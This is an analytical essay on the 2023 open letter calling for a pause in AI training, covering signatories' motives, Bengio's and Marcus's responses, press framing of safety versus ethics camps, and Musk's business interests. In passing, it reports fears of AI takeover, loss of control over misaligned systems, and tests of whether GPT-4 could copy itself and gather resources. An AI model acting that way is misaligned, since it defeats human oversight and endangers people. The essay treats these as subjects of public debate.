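Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, whom they could be confident of reaching. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They asked for half-hour conversations, spoke with 21 signatories, and offered two online forms to people who had no time to talk. On the forms, people explained why they had signed and what outcome they wanted. They also rated statements from 1 to 5, such as that a moratorium was necessary,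 that one would happen, and that the letter reflected their own thoughts.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". They signed anyway to draw attention to how fast AI was developing. Vardi valued the letter as a public statement from tech leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

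Respondents hoped to reach companies, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, the professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and did not expect a thousand signatures to change anything by themselves. Others wanted the public to understand the technology better. These aims differed from the headline's call for a pause, and a signatory could consider the letter a success even if no laboratory stopped training.

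Struckman and Kupiec write that "a few" people shared the letter's focus on existential risk, while "many" cared far more about problems of the day. They do not say how many put existential risk first, and the ratings on their forms cannot show this because people were not asked to rank the two concerns. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was among the few. He argued that even a 1% chance that powerful AI would wipe out humanity was reason enough not to build it. Vardi, by contrast, said that "Doomsday is not upon us" and wanted to deal with the clear and present danger.

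Many of the harms that respondents named resembled those in the statement. Winfield was angry that companies outsource content moderation to poorly paid workers abroad and give them no psychological support for the disturbing material they see. Reiner feared that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states. Several respondents worried about misinformation, and most worried about lost jobs. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, thought it dangerous for a program to give people information as if it were human, which is close to Bender's objection to treating software as a mind. Few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned the taking of artists' work.

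This overlap, though found in only a handful of interviews, is enough to show that not all the signatories were longtermists and that some cared about exploited workers. The four authors did not claim otherwise. They called FLI a longtermist organisation and were dismayed at the people who had joined it, and Struckman and Kupiec themselves write that Tegmark and FLI see a significant existential risk in the current path of AI. The signatories' private reasons do not change what the drafters wrote. Those reasons may even strengthen the four authors' complaint, since people who cared mainly about present harms had signed a letter that hardly mentioned those harms.

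The study cannot show what share of signatories thought this way. Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They emailed early signatories with public addresses, many of them academics, and about three quarters of those they emailed did not contribute. At least one person they quote, the retired Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, so some people may have stressed present harms more than they would have when they signed.

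### Later answers to critics

Bengio gave critics the longest reply. In his post on why he signed, he distanced himself from much of what longtermists had written. He argued that people should weigh each risk by its size and probability, and that more distant risks are more uncertain. Damage to people alive today "should not be put aside", he wrote, because it is much more tangible. He denied that the letter claimed GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He considered it both dangerous and likely that people would misuse such tools, or use them without understanding the consequences. He also feared that more powerful tools would concentrate power in the hands of a few people, companies or countries.

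These views are hard to reconcile with how the statement described the letter's supporters. But Bengio was speaking for himself, and he said that other signatories might disagree. He also did not adequately answer the question of whether fears about AI were science fiction. He replied that researchers had already documented discrimination and the military use of autonomous drones, but these harms, though real, do not show that anyone will lose control of a more advanced system.

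He tackled that problem more directly in June. Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that governments made no relevant new rules:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
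- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Someone who gives A and D a probability of 50% each, and B and C 20% each, gets 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.5, or 9%. Someone who gives A only 2%, and agrees about everything else, gets 0.36%. The four authors dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary, so their disagreement with Bengio begins at A. The formula shows how much of the disagreement can come from a single estimate, though it doesn't settle who is right.

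In the same FAQ, Bengio considered the objection that emphasizing existential risk draws attention away from current harms and from "marginalized voices". He called this a very important point, but answered that nobody would ignore future sea level rise just because climate change was already causing droughts. He added that regulators need many of the same tools for both kinds of risk, such as audits, oversight and tests for harm. An inspector who could examine a model could check it for racial bias as well as dangerous abilities.

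He also claimed that media attention to existential risk was helping efforts to address current harms "more than any other previous attempt", and cited declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, then the leaders of the United States and Britain. The declarations are weak evidence for such a strong claim, because they show that politicians were paying attention but did not yet protect people such as content moderators and artists.

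By the following summer Bengio was less patient. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) reported that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He found this request odd in a democracy, and said nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet so that forced child labour gets more attention. He would have understood the request if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, but he thought they had none. With the stakes so high and the timing so uncertain, he thought the subject deserved attention even if the probability was low.

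The comparison with climate change is of limited help because climate change and child labour are separate subjects with their own experts and laws, whereas people worried about different harms from AI often compete for a place in the same hearing or bill. Bengio also set too high a standard by expecting his critics to prove that catastrophe is impossible. To show that the emphasis is a mistake, they need only show that catastrophe is unlikely enough, and the harm to other work large enough. His argument is stronger when he points out that people inside the leading laboratories think AGI could be only a few years away, so the danger may be near. If they are right, the case for concern does not depend on trillions of future people.

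Bengio ended by appealing to shared interests. He wrote that both camps want governments to oversee AI companies, and that the tech lobby had already blocked or weakened legislation in many countries. He thought that fighting among people who want to protect the public made it less likely that any of them would succeed.

Gary Marcus's position was harder for the four ethics researchers to dismiss, because he shared much of their scepticism about language models. On the day the letter became public, Marcus wrote that he had not helped draft it but wanted caution until people better understood the risks and benefits. He asked how anyone could tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had not published the model's architecture or training data. The four researchers had demanded in their statement that companies disclose both.

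In *The Open Letter Controversy*, a follow-up on the dispute, Marcus complained of "corporate irresponsibility" and a lack of regulation, and said that he would be speaking about both short-term and long-term risk. One reader replied that his position had been lost because of his association with FLI and others who promote stories about AGI. The supporters' replies did not remove this drawback of signing, since newspapers printed signatories' names without their reservations.

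Marcus continued to seek common ground with people who expected AGI sooner than he did. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he wrote that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, disagreed about whether such networks understand the world but shared most of their concerns. One of his own was that language models contribute to misinformation. But the Taipei Times (2023) reported that he did not sign a shorter statement that spring, signed by Sam Altman and others, which called on world leaders to reduce "the risk of extinction" from AI. On the EA Forum, a commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction* who had signed FLI's letter welcomed the shorter text, saying that a single simple claim would keep the discussion on topic.

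## How the press made it ethicists against doomers

News outlets began reporting on the pause letter on 29 March 2023. By the time the four authors published their statement on 31 March, journalists had already quoted tweets by Bender and Gebru and begun sorting the letter's critics into groups. The statement became part of a quarrel they were already covering, and they left out most of its proposals for regulation.

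### Whether the early coverage was favourable

The ethics researchers wrote that they were dismayed by the "positive media coverage" of the letter. Some early news reports mainly repeated FLI's letter. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) listed the dangers in the letter, from disinformation to lost jobs, though it described the worst of them as "out of the realms of science fiction". Fortune (2023) quoted Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, calling the moratorium "a terrible idea". Ng did not want progress beyond GPT-4 to stop, so his objection had little in common with the researchers'.

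Some commentators were friendlier. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reported Bender's view that the letter was a "hot mess" and granted that the criticisms were "good and necessary", but sided with the letter because AI was changing faster than society could absorb. The columnist Peggy Noonan quoted the letter's line about "unelected tech leaders" and added, "That is true." In *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, she wanted the pause to last longer than six months.

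But coverage hostile to the letter also appeared before the statement did. On 30 March, Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023) put Bender's verdict in its headline and reported Gebru's complaint that her paper had been misused. The same day, Meyer's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) described much of the commentary as critical and put Bender's argument first. A handful of articles cannot establish the average tone of the week, but these do show that the authors' complaint was fair about some commentary and too sweeping as a description of the press.

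### What survived of the statement

The table compares four outlets that covered the authors' criticism between 31 March and 3 April.

| Outlet | Headline | Voices | Proposals for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Experts "disown" a "Musk-backed campaign" | Mitchell, Bender, Gebru, Dori-Hacohen, Tegmark, Hendrycks | None from the authors |
| Fox Business | Experts "slam" the letter: "Fearmongering" | The four authors, through the statement, and several people from the Reuters story | Watermarking, in passing |
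| PC Gamer | The letter "is getting blasted by the very researchers it cites" | The four authors, through the statement; Mitchell and Dori-Hacohen | Transparency, accountability and labour, in one sentence |
| Marketplace | "Do we have an AI hype problem?" | Bender | Her complaint that no rule requires transparency or watermarks |

Reuters did not mention the statement. Its story opened with "four artificial intelligence experts", whom readers could easily mistake for the four people who wrote the statement. Three of them, Mitchell, Gebru and Bender, had written it, but the fourth was Dori-Hacohen, who had no part in it. The story did not mention McMillan-Major, who wrote the statement with the other three.

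Fox Business quoted the statement at length but left out the three harms it listed, its attack on longtermism and its whole passage on transparency rules. Readers learned what the authors disliked, including "exploitative practices", but very little about what they wanted a government to do. Fox Business also printed FLI's answer to the charge that it ignored present harms, without telling readers which harms the authors had listed.

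PC Gamer, a video game magazine, gave the fullest account of the four outlets. It listed all three harms, explained longtermism and said under the headline that the researchers still wanted AI development "to change dramatically". But like the other three, it omitted the researchers' most specific demand, that companies document and disclose their training data and the architecture of their models.

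Journalists could report such proposals, as Vice did. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Vice that the letter was "misdirection", and Vice printed her alternatives, which were more transparency about training data and laws on where and when companies may use language models. The authors' own proposals were also easy to find, since regulation comes in the second sentence of their summary. The most likely explanation is that a quarrel over a citation made a better headline, and the verbs in the headlines fit that.

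Several outlets also identified the letter with Elon Musk, its most famous signatory. Reuters called it "Musk-backed", PC Gamer "Musk-signed" and the Mail & Guardian "Elon Musk's AI letter", although Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it. Headlines featured Bengio much less, though FLI had consulted him on the text. Readers could easily have thought the dispute was between a billionaire and some academics.

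A smaller error was the report that all four authors worked at DAIR. Reuters and Marketplace gave Mitchell's and Bender's employers correctly, and PC Gamer accurately wrote that the four had issued their response "via" DAIR.

### From a dispute to two camps

The picture of two camps also predates the statement. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), published on 30 March, described a split "between different factions of AI's critics". It put "longtermist" critics like Musk on one side and "another camp" on the other, which thought that the letter exaggerated the power of language models and that worry about a distant apocalypse drew attention away from bias and misinformation. Axios used Bender as its example of the second camp.

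Axios summarised the second camp fairly but was less accurate about the first, describing its fear as an AI with "the goal of destroying humanity". FLI had written about losing control, which could happen with a system pursuing some other goal. Axios also described a third group, which later accounts of two camps often left out. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank, said that "Skynet is not on the horizon" and wanted the United States to keep advancing.

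The division between AI safety and AI ethics was older than the letter. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to philosophical work on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned into a technical research programme in 2016. It traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. The press turned the division into a public dispute with well-known people on each side.

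The labels "ethicists" and "doomers" took longer to settle. None of the four headlines in the table contains either word. The authors used neither in their statement and called FLI a "longtermist organization" instead. Platformer did use "doomer-ism", in its own paraphrase of Bender's argument about hype.

### Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 2 May, in the best-known exchange in the story of two camps, a CNN interviewer asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Gebru. According to the transcript in the LessWrong post *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he replied that "they were rather different concerns from mine". He said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially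 serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. One reader suspected that the post had cut off a softer ending, but checked the source and found the answer complete.

Taken literally, Hinton's words meant that biased or toxic software does not threaten humanity's survival, and Gebru and her colleagues had never claimed that it did. But he had been asked whether he should have stood by colleagues, and as an answer to that question, his comparison of risks sounds like a reason for not supporting them.

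His critics took it that way. Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru lost her job. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes her as saying it was "a privilege" for him to skip over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

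Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had become president of the Signal Foundation, was harsher. She told Fast Company that Hinton was on an "autumn-years redemption tour" after failing to show up when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking real risks. Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment. Hasnain, in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, excerpts her answer to the CNN remark. She found it "stunning" that anyone would speak this way about harms that were already happening, and said that Black people, women and disabled people were among those most affected.

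Mitchell and Whittaker had a strong case about Hinton's conduct. He had enough standing at Google that his support might have mattered in 2020, and he risked much less by speaking up after he retired. His past silence doesn't affect whether he was right about machines taking over, though. If he was right, the people Whittaker named would be in danger along with everyone else. Ranking the two kinds of harm requires some estimate of how likely a takeover is, and in these exchanges neither side offered one that the other would have accepted.

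Hinton, the most famous person to warn of catastrophe that spring, did not support the pause. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 May that he had said "I'm in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk" but had called a pause "utterly unrealistic". He told CNN that he had not signed the letter because China would carry on if America stopped, and because it is very hard to verify whether people have stopped.

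### Studies of how the news covered AI

Coverage of one letter is weak evidence of how the press treated AI risk in general. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. They used 41 keywords to find about 1.2 million articles, kept those from national news outlets that an independent website had rated for political leaning, and downloaded 42,853. Paywalls and missing pages blocked most of the rest. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to select the articles that described harmful effects of AI and summarise each effect, which left 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

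The share of these articles that mentioned each kind of risk was as follows. One article can count under several headings.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or sexual material | 8.3% |
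| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than those on the left (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental damage less often (0.7% against 2.4%). The largest single theme was the economy, at 25.3%, and on these figures most of the news was about neither extinction nor the particular harms in the statement.

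The study counts a passing mention as much as a front-page investigation, and its average over almost three years can hide a surge in the spring of 2023. GPT-4o also made many errors when it sorted the harms. On 1,060 harms that Allaham and colleagues had labelled by hand, the model scored 0.60 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. They therefore reported only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the relevant cases. The dropped categories included risks to do with structure and power, so the study cannot show how often journalists wrote about the concentration of power, the third harm in the statement.

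*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares media coverage before and after the release of ChatGPT, sorting sentences by "frames", the kinds of situation that words call to mind. Words of warning made up a much larger share afterwards. Words for a dangerous situation, which need not specify who is in danger, increased more than words for someone or something at risk. Journalists also wrote more often of "AI risks" without explaining which ones they meant. That vagueness would have made it easy to present people with different fears as opponents on the single question of whether AI is dangerous.

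### How separate the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller tested whether the two communities work separately. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword by accident. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Roytburg and Miller then gave each author one of the same three labels, based on that author's papers, and mapped who had written with whom.

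Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Pairing researchers at random from two groups of similar size would give about 50%. Links between the communities depended on a small number of people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the community labels at random.

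These results support the idea of two communities, but less strongly than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests. Part of that figure comes from the method, because the keywords in a shared paper help decide each co-author's label, so co-authors will tend to have the same one. Most pairs of specialisms in computer science would probably show something similar. The 58.0% is also less striking beside the 52.9% from shuffled labels, because a few people with very many co-authors will sit on most paths in any such network.

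Authors with mixed records are a bigger problem for the picture of two camps. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) had used the vocabulary of both fields, though a shared keyword is weak evidence of a shared outlook. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were internal. Those percentages give an overall internal share of exactly 83.1% if every collaboration was within safety, within ethics or between the two. That leaves no separate category for mixed authors, so the calculation seems either to omit them or to assign them to a side.

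Roytburg and Miller warn that co-authorship does not show who reads or influences whom, and that they left out journals, preprints and company reports. They cite "broad support" for the 2023 moratorium as evidence that both communities criticise unrestrained AI development. The claim of broad support is doubtful, because although some ethics researchers signed the letter, four of the best known publicly condemned it.

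### Who fits neither camp

The two-camp story captures real differences. Roytburg and Miller point to separate conferences, university departments and sources of funding. They also describe how safety research has been influenced by effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and treats existential risk as a long-term priority. The two communities also explain failure differently. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institution that built the system and the inequalities in its data. Because their explanations differ, they often want different remedies.

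The division between ethicists and doomers describes the argument about the pause poorly, because it merges the question of whether AI might cause a catastrophe with the question of whether laboratories should pause. Bengio and Hinton both feared catastrophe, but only Bengio signed the letter. Several signatories told Struckman and Kupiec that they cared mostly about present harms. Bender and Castro both dismissed the fear of catastrophe and opposed the letter, but Bender wanted tighter rules for AI companies, while Castro wanted the industry to press ahead.

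Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, is also hard to place in either camp. He told Vice that the letter's questions about nonhuman minds were "ridiculous", but he wrote on Twitter that these were "valid long-term concerns" which people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. Dori-Hacohen accepted existential risk as a subject and argued that existing AI already added to it. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that talk of extinction was "harmful" to practical policy. His criticism resembled the statement's, although he ran the kind of company it called on governments to regulate.

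At least one journalist noticed early that the debate had more than two sides. On 30 March, Meyer gave five reasons for opposing the pause. Two of them, that companies would not stop making money and that China would gain an advantage, had nothing to do with either camp. In June, in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, Meyer (2023) counted "at least three extremes": people trying to prevent doomsday, who he thought dominated public discussion; investors such as Marc Andreessen, who wanted to build as fast as possible; and firm critics of the industry such as Whittaker.

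The leading supporters of the pause mostly rejected the choice between camps. FLI did so in its FAQ, and Bengio told O'Brien that short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious. He also thought that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help, which makes "doomer" a poor name for him. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had less reason to play down the division, since they believed that FLI's ideology was part of the danger. But "ethicist" is also a poor name for Bender, a linguist, and Gebru, a computer scientist. Their claim that language models do not understand language is technical, and a reader who knows them only as ethicists may mistake it for a moral preference.

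The milder labels, "safety" and "ethics", have lasted. In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller still used them to divide researchers, though they argued that the two groups should share conferences and test models for both kinds of failure at once.

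## Whose interests the letter served

In the DAIR statement, the four researchers criticized the whole industry. They wrote that the "profit motive" drives the race towards larger systems, that academics enjoying the AI boom are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", and that society should not have to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". They did not claim that Elon Musk or anyone else had signed the pause letter to make money, though so many headlines tied the letter to Musk that some readers suspected that it served his business.

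They came closer to making the charge elsewhere. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She could have meant donors, signatories or anyone who shares FLI's outlook. Bender also came closer when she told Marketplace that such warnings are a sales technique.

Bender and Hanna (2023) make this criticism most bluntly in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, an episode of the podcast that Bender makes with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. In an introduction the hosts added after the recording of 7 April 2023, Bender calls the letter "inherently disingenuous" and says it came from "the very people poised to profit" from more sales of AI. In the recording, Hanna complained that the criticisms getting attention fitted a business model that would suit the critics. She asked technology journalists to consider who signs such letters and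 "who's getting rich off these things", and Bender agreed. Hanna gave Musk and Altman as examples of people with a large platform, although Altman had not signed.

Many of the signatories do not fit the description "poised to profit". In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute counted over 1,500 professors among them. It also counted over 1,800 chief executives, but did not say how many of their companies sold AI.

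Critics said that people backed the letter to slow down OpenAI, that it would lead to rules only big companies can afford to follow, and that it advertised AI products by calling them dangerously powerful. Each accusation needs different evidence. A letter can serve a company's interests without anyone having written or signed it for that purpose, so evidence that a company benefited is not evidence that anyone intended it to.

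### Slowing OpenAI down

Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist, made an early and clear version of the accusation about OpenAI in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post of 30 March 2023. He pointed out that FLI had set the limit at GPT-4, which people then thought was the most powerful model. OpenAI would have to stop, while companies with weaker models, many of which employed signatories, could keep improving them until they caught up. If the drafters had really wanted to reduce the danger, he argued, they could have set the limit much lower and should have asked for a longer pause.

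If Spinellis was right, OpenAI's rivals should have welcomed the letter. Some people at rival companies did sign, including Mostaque of Stability AI and three DeepMind researchers, and nobody from OpenAI did. On his reasoning, a pause would also have given Google and Cohere time to catch up without giving anything up themselves, but the heads of both companies were cool or hostile. According to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem" and thought its backers probably wanted to start a conversation. Cohere's Aidan Gomez said it was "not plausibly implementable". Their reactions count against the idea that OpenAI's competitors were behind the letter.

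The threshold is also weaker evidence than Spinellis thought. A lower threshold would have protected OpenAI's lead by stopping rivals from matching a model it was already selling. Even at the level FLI chose, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4.

### Musk, xAI and the money behind FLI

Musk had a clear business interest. He co-founded OpenAI and was its biggest initial donor, as Fortune reported when the letter came out. He left its board in 2018 and later criticised the company for launching a for-profit arm and taking billions from Microsoft.

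SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business register, dates the formation of X.AI Corp., a for-profit company, to 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the pause letter and 19 days before its release. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that Musk was the sole director. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* cited a report that he had bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, and BusinessWorld cited a *Financial Times* report that he wanted a start-up to rival OpenAI. Musk therefore stood to gain from a delay at OpenAI when he signed. Most readers of the letter could not have known this, since the press reported the filing only in April.

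The subject came up in court in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not mentioned xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures, which does not explain why he did not disclose xAI. According to the same account, Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada record shows that the incorporation came first, which makes the omission look worse.

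The rest of the trial is less helpful. Savitt told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own company, according to ABC News. Both men were Musk's opponents in the lawsuit and had reason to describe him this way.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had no such stake, and she also saw a tension. Fortune (2026) reported that she told Musk's lawyers that despite the risks he was creating a company "in the exact same space". Piedmont Exedra quotes her as calling it "ironic" that he was developing the same technology. But she said the trial was not about the safety of AI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but its verdict in a dispute about a charity did not settle why Musk had signed the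 letter.

Some evidence suggests that Musk's fears were sincere. He funded grants for AI safety research soon after FLI's founding in 2014, years before xAI existed. Mollman reported that in June 2023 he told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to put his view on record. If he meant it, he was not counting on the pause to give xAI time. But he said this nearly three months after the letter came out, when it was already clear that the companies would not stop. Musk could have feared advanced AI and also wanted to beat OpenAI, and the evidence does not show which mattered more to him when he signed.

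The letter gained Musk no time, whatever he intended, because the laboratories did not pause. The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand* reports that he told the court in 2026 that xAI had a "very small market share" and was only "technically" a competitor. He had a reason to play down his company at that trial, and its later size doesn't show what he hoped for in 2023.

Dori-Hacohen also accused Musk of hypocrisy over misinformation. The letter warns of "propaganda and untruth", and she told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for him to sign it, given a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought the company. Twitter was also about to charge new fees for research data, and she said this had directly affected her laboratory's work on misinformation.

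Musk's motives would matter more if he had shaped the text, but Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it. Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow the competition, and added, "This is not about one company." FLI's FAQ agrees with his account of the drafting. Tegmark and FLI are not neutral, but Savitt's reported question at the trial gives no reason to doubt them, because it was about what Musk had failed to disclose.

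Musk could also have influenced FLI through money. Reuters first called his foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major" donor. PC Gamer called the foundation FLI's "largest listed donor" for 2021. But Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave far more that year, according to the profile *Future of Life Institute* on InfluenceWatch, a site run by an advocacy group. FLI's *Finances* page also calls Buterin its "largest donor by far".

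| Year | Money received or spent by FLI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $4.2 million from the Musk Foundation | PC Gamer |
| 2021 | $665.8 million in cryptocurrency from Buterin | InfluenceWatch |
| 2023 | Income of $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000 | InfluenceWatch |
| 2024 | $85,000 from individual and new donors; about $17 million spent | Future of Life Institute |
| 2025 | $46.2 million spent | Future of Life Institute |

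Musk's gift in 2021 was less than 1% of the stated value of Buterin's, although FLI may not have been able to sell that much cryptocurrency at its full price. FLI relied mostly on Buterin's money in the year of the letter, so financial dependence on Musk is a poor explanation for the letter. FLI now refuses donations from any company trying to build AGI, including Musk's SpaceXAI, but the rule as worded does not cover the private foundations of people who own such companies.

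The four authors' remark about academics is harder to check because they gave no figures. Some financial ties do exist. Musk's money started FLI's academic grants, and Stuart Russell, whom FLI consulted on the letter, testified for Musk in 2026 at $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News. *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* notes that Russell was the only expert witness Musk called. But a fee in 2026 is not evidence of Russell's motives in 2023, and he did not defend Musk's own company when he told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was a threat to humanity.

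Academics who depended on the big AI companies would also have had a reason not to sign, since the letter asked those companies to pause training. Critics had commercial ties too. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which had its own stake in the AI market, but that does not make her arguments wrong.

### Rules that suit large companies

Established companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can pay for lawyers, audits and licences that newcomers cannot afford. If the letter served that interest, it would probably propose requirements that are expensive for small companies, let the big laboratories help write the rules, and leave out the rules those laboratories would dislike most.

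The letter partly fits this description. As reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), it would have the companies help write the safety protocols, and so help decide what counted as safe. FLI also asked for auditing and certification, which cost money. It did not ask for the compulsory disclosure of training data and model architectures that the four authors wanted, from which companies with valuable secrets would have the most to lose.

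Other parts of the letter give much less support to the claim that it protected large AI companies from competition. The pause itself would not have restricted small companies. FLI also asked for liability, which threatens the companies with the most users. OpenAI's staff did not sign the letter, as they might have if they thought these rules would protect the company from competition.

FLI noted in its FAQ that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had called for regulation. Bender suspected that such companies wanted to set the terms themselves. In the podcast, she discussed OpenAI's warning, in its safety report on GPT-4, that releasing the model could push other companies to go faster. As she saw it, OpenAI was joining an arms race while telling everyone to "follow us for how to do it carefully". Her suspicion is reasonable for a company that was selling GPT-4, but it applies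 less well to FLI, which was asking for the race to stop.

### Warnings as advertising

On the podcast, Hanna called the letter "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word for criticism that accepts and repeats the inflated claims made for a technology. A critic may do this without intending to help the company, so the word describes what the letter did rather than why people backed it, which was the subject of Bender's word "disingenuous". The letter was criti-hype only if its claims about AI were inflated.

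If companies profit from warnings about their own products, they can be expected to issue them freely but avoid any that would hurt them. AI companies largely behaved this way in 2023. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described tests of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, which Bender thought was the most ridiculous piece of criti-hype in the document. She also pointed out that the report did not describe the model's training data and that its privacy section was two paragraphs long.

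In May, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the short statement on the risk of extinction from AI (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement did not ask their companies to do anything, unlike the pause letter, which neither man had signed.

But an executive who sincerely feared a catastrophe might also have signed a warning and refused to stop alone, because rivals would carry on. And not every executive treated talk of catastrophe as good publicity. Mollman reported that Gomez, whose company, Cohere, also sold language models, called debating human extinction "an absurd use of our time".

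FLI is unlikely to have written the letter as advertising, since it did not sell AI and used OpenAI's own words about slowing down to demand that the company do so. In its FAQ, FLI answered the charge of hype by admitting that it might be wrong to expect AGI soon, but arguing that the consequences would be profound if it was right. That is a fair defence of raising the subject, but companies could still benefit from the publicity.

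FLI may well have helped AI companies without meaning to. It told a very large audience that AI was becoming "human-competitive", which gave customers who believed it a new reason to buy AI products and investors a new reason to fund them. Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that in the six months after the letter companies and consumers had "only accelerated their adoption" of AI. But companies were rushing out rivals to ChatGPT before the letter appeared, so the faster adoption does not show that the letter increased sales.

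### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

By 2026 Bender was making the charge against the AI companies. In January Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quoted her as saying that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money". In May Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported what she had told the BBC for the article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". She said the companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

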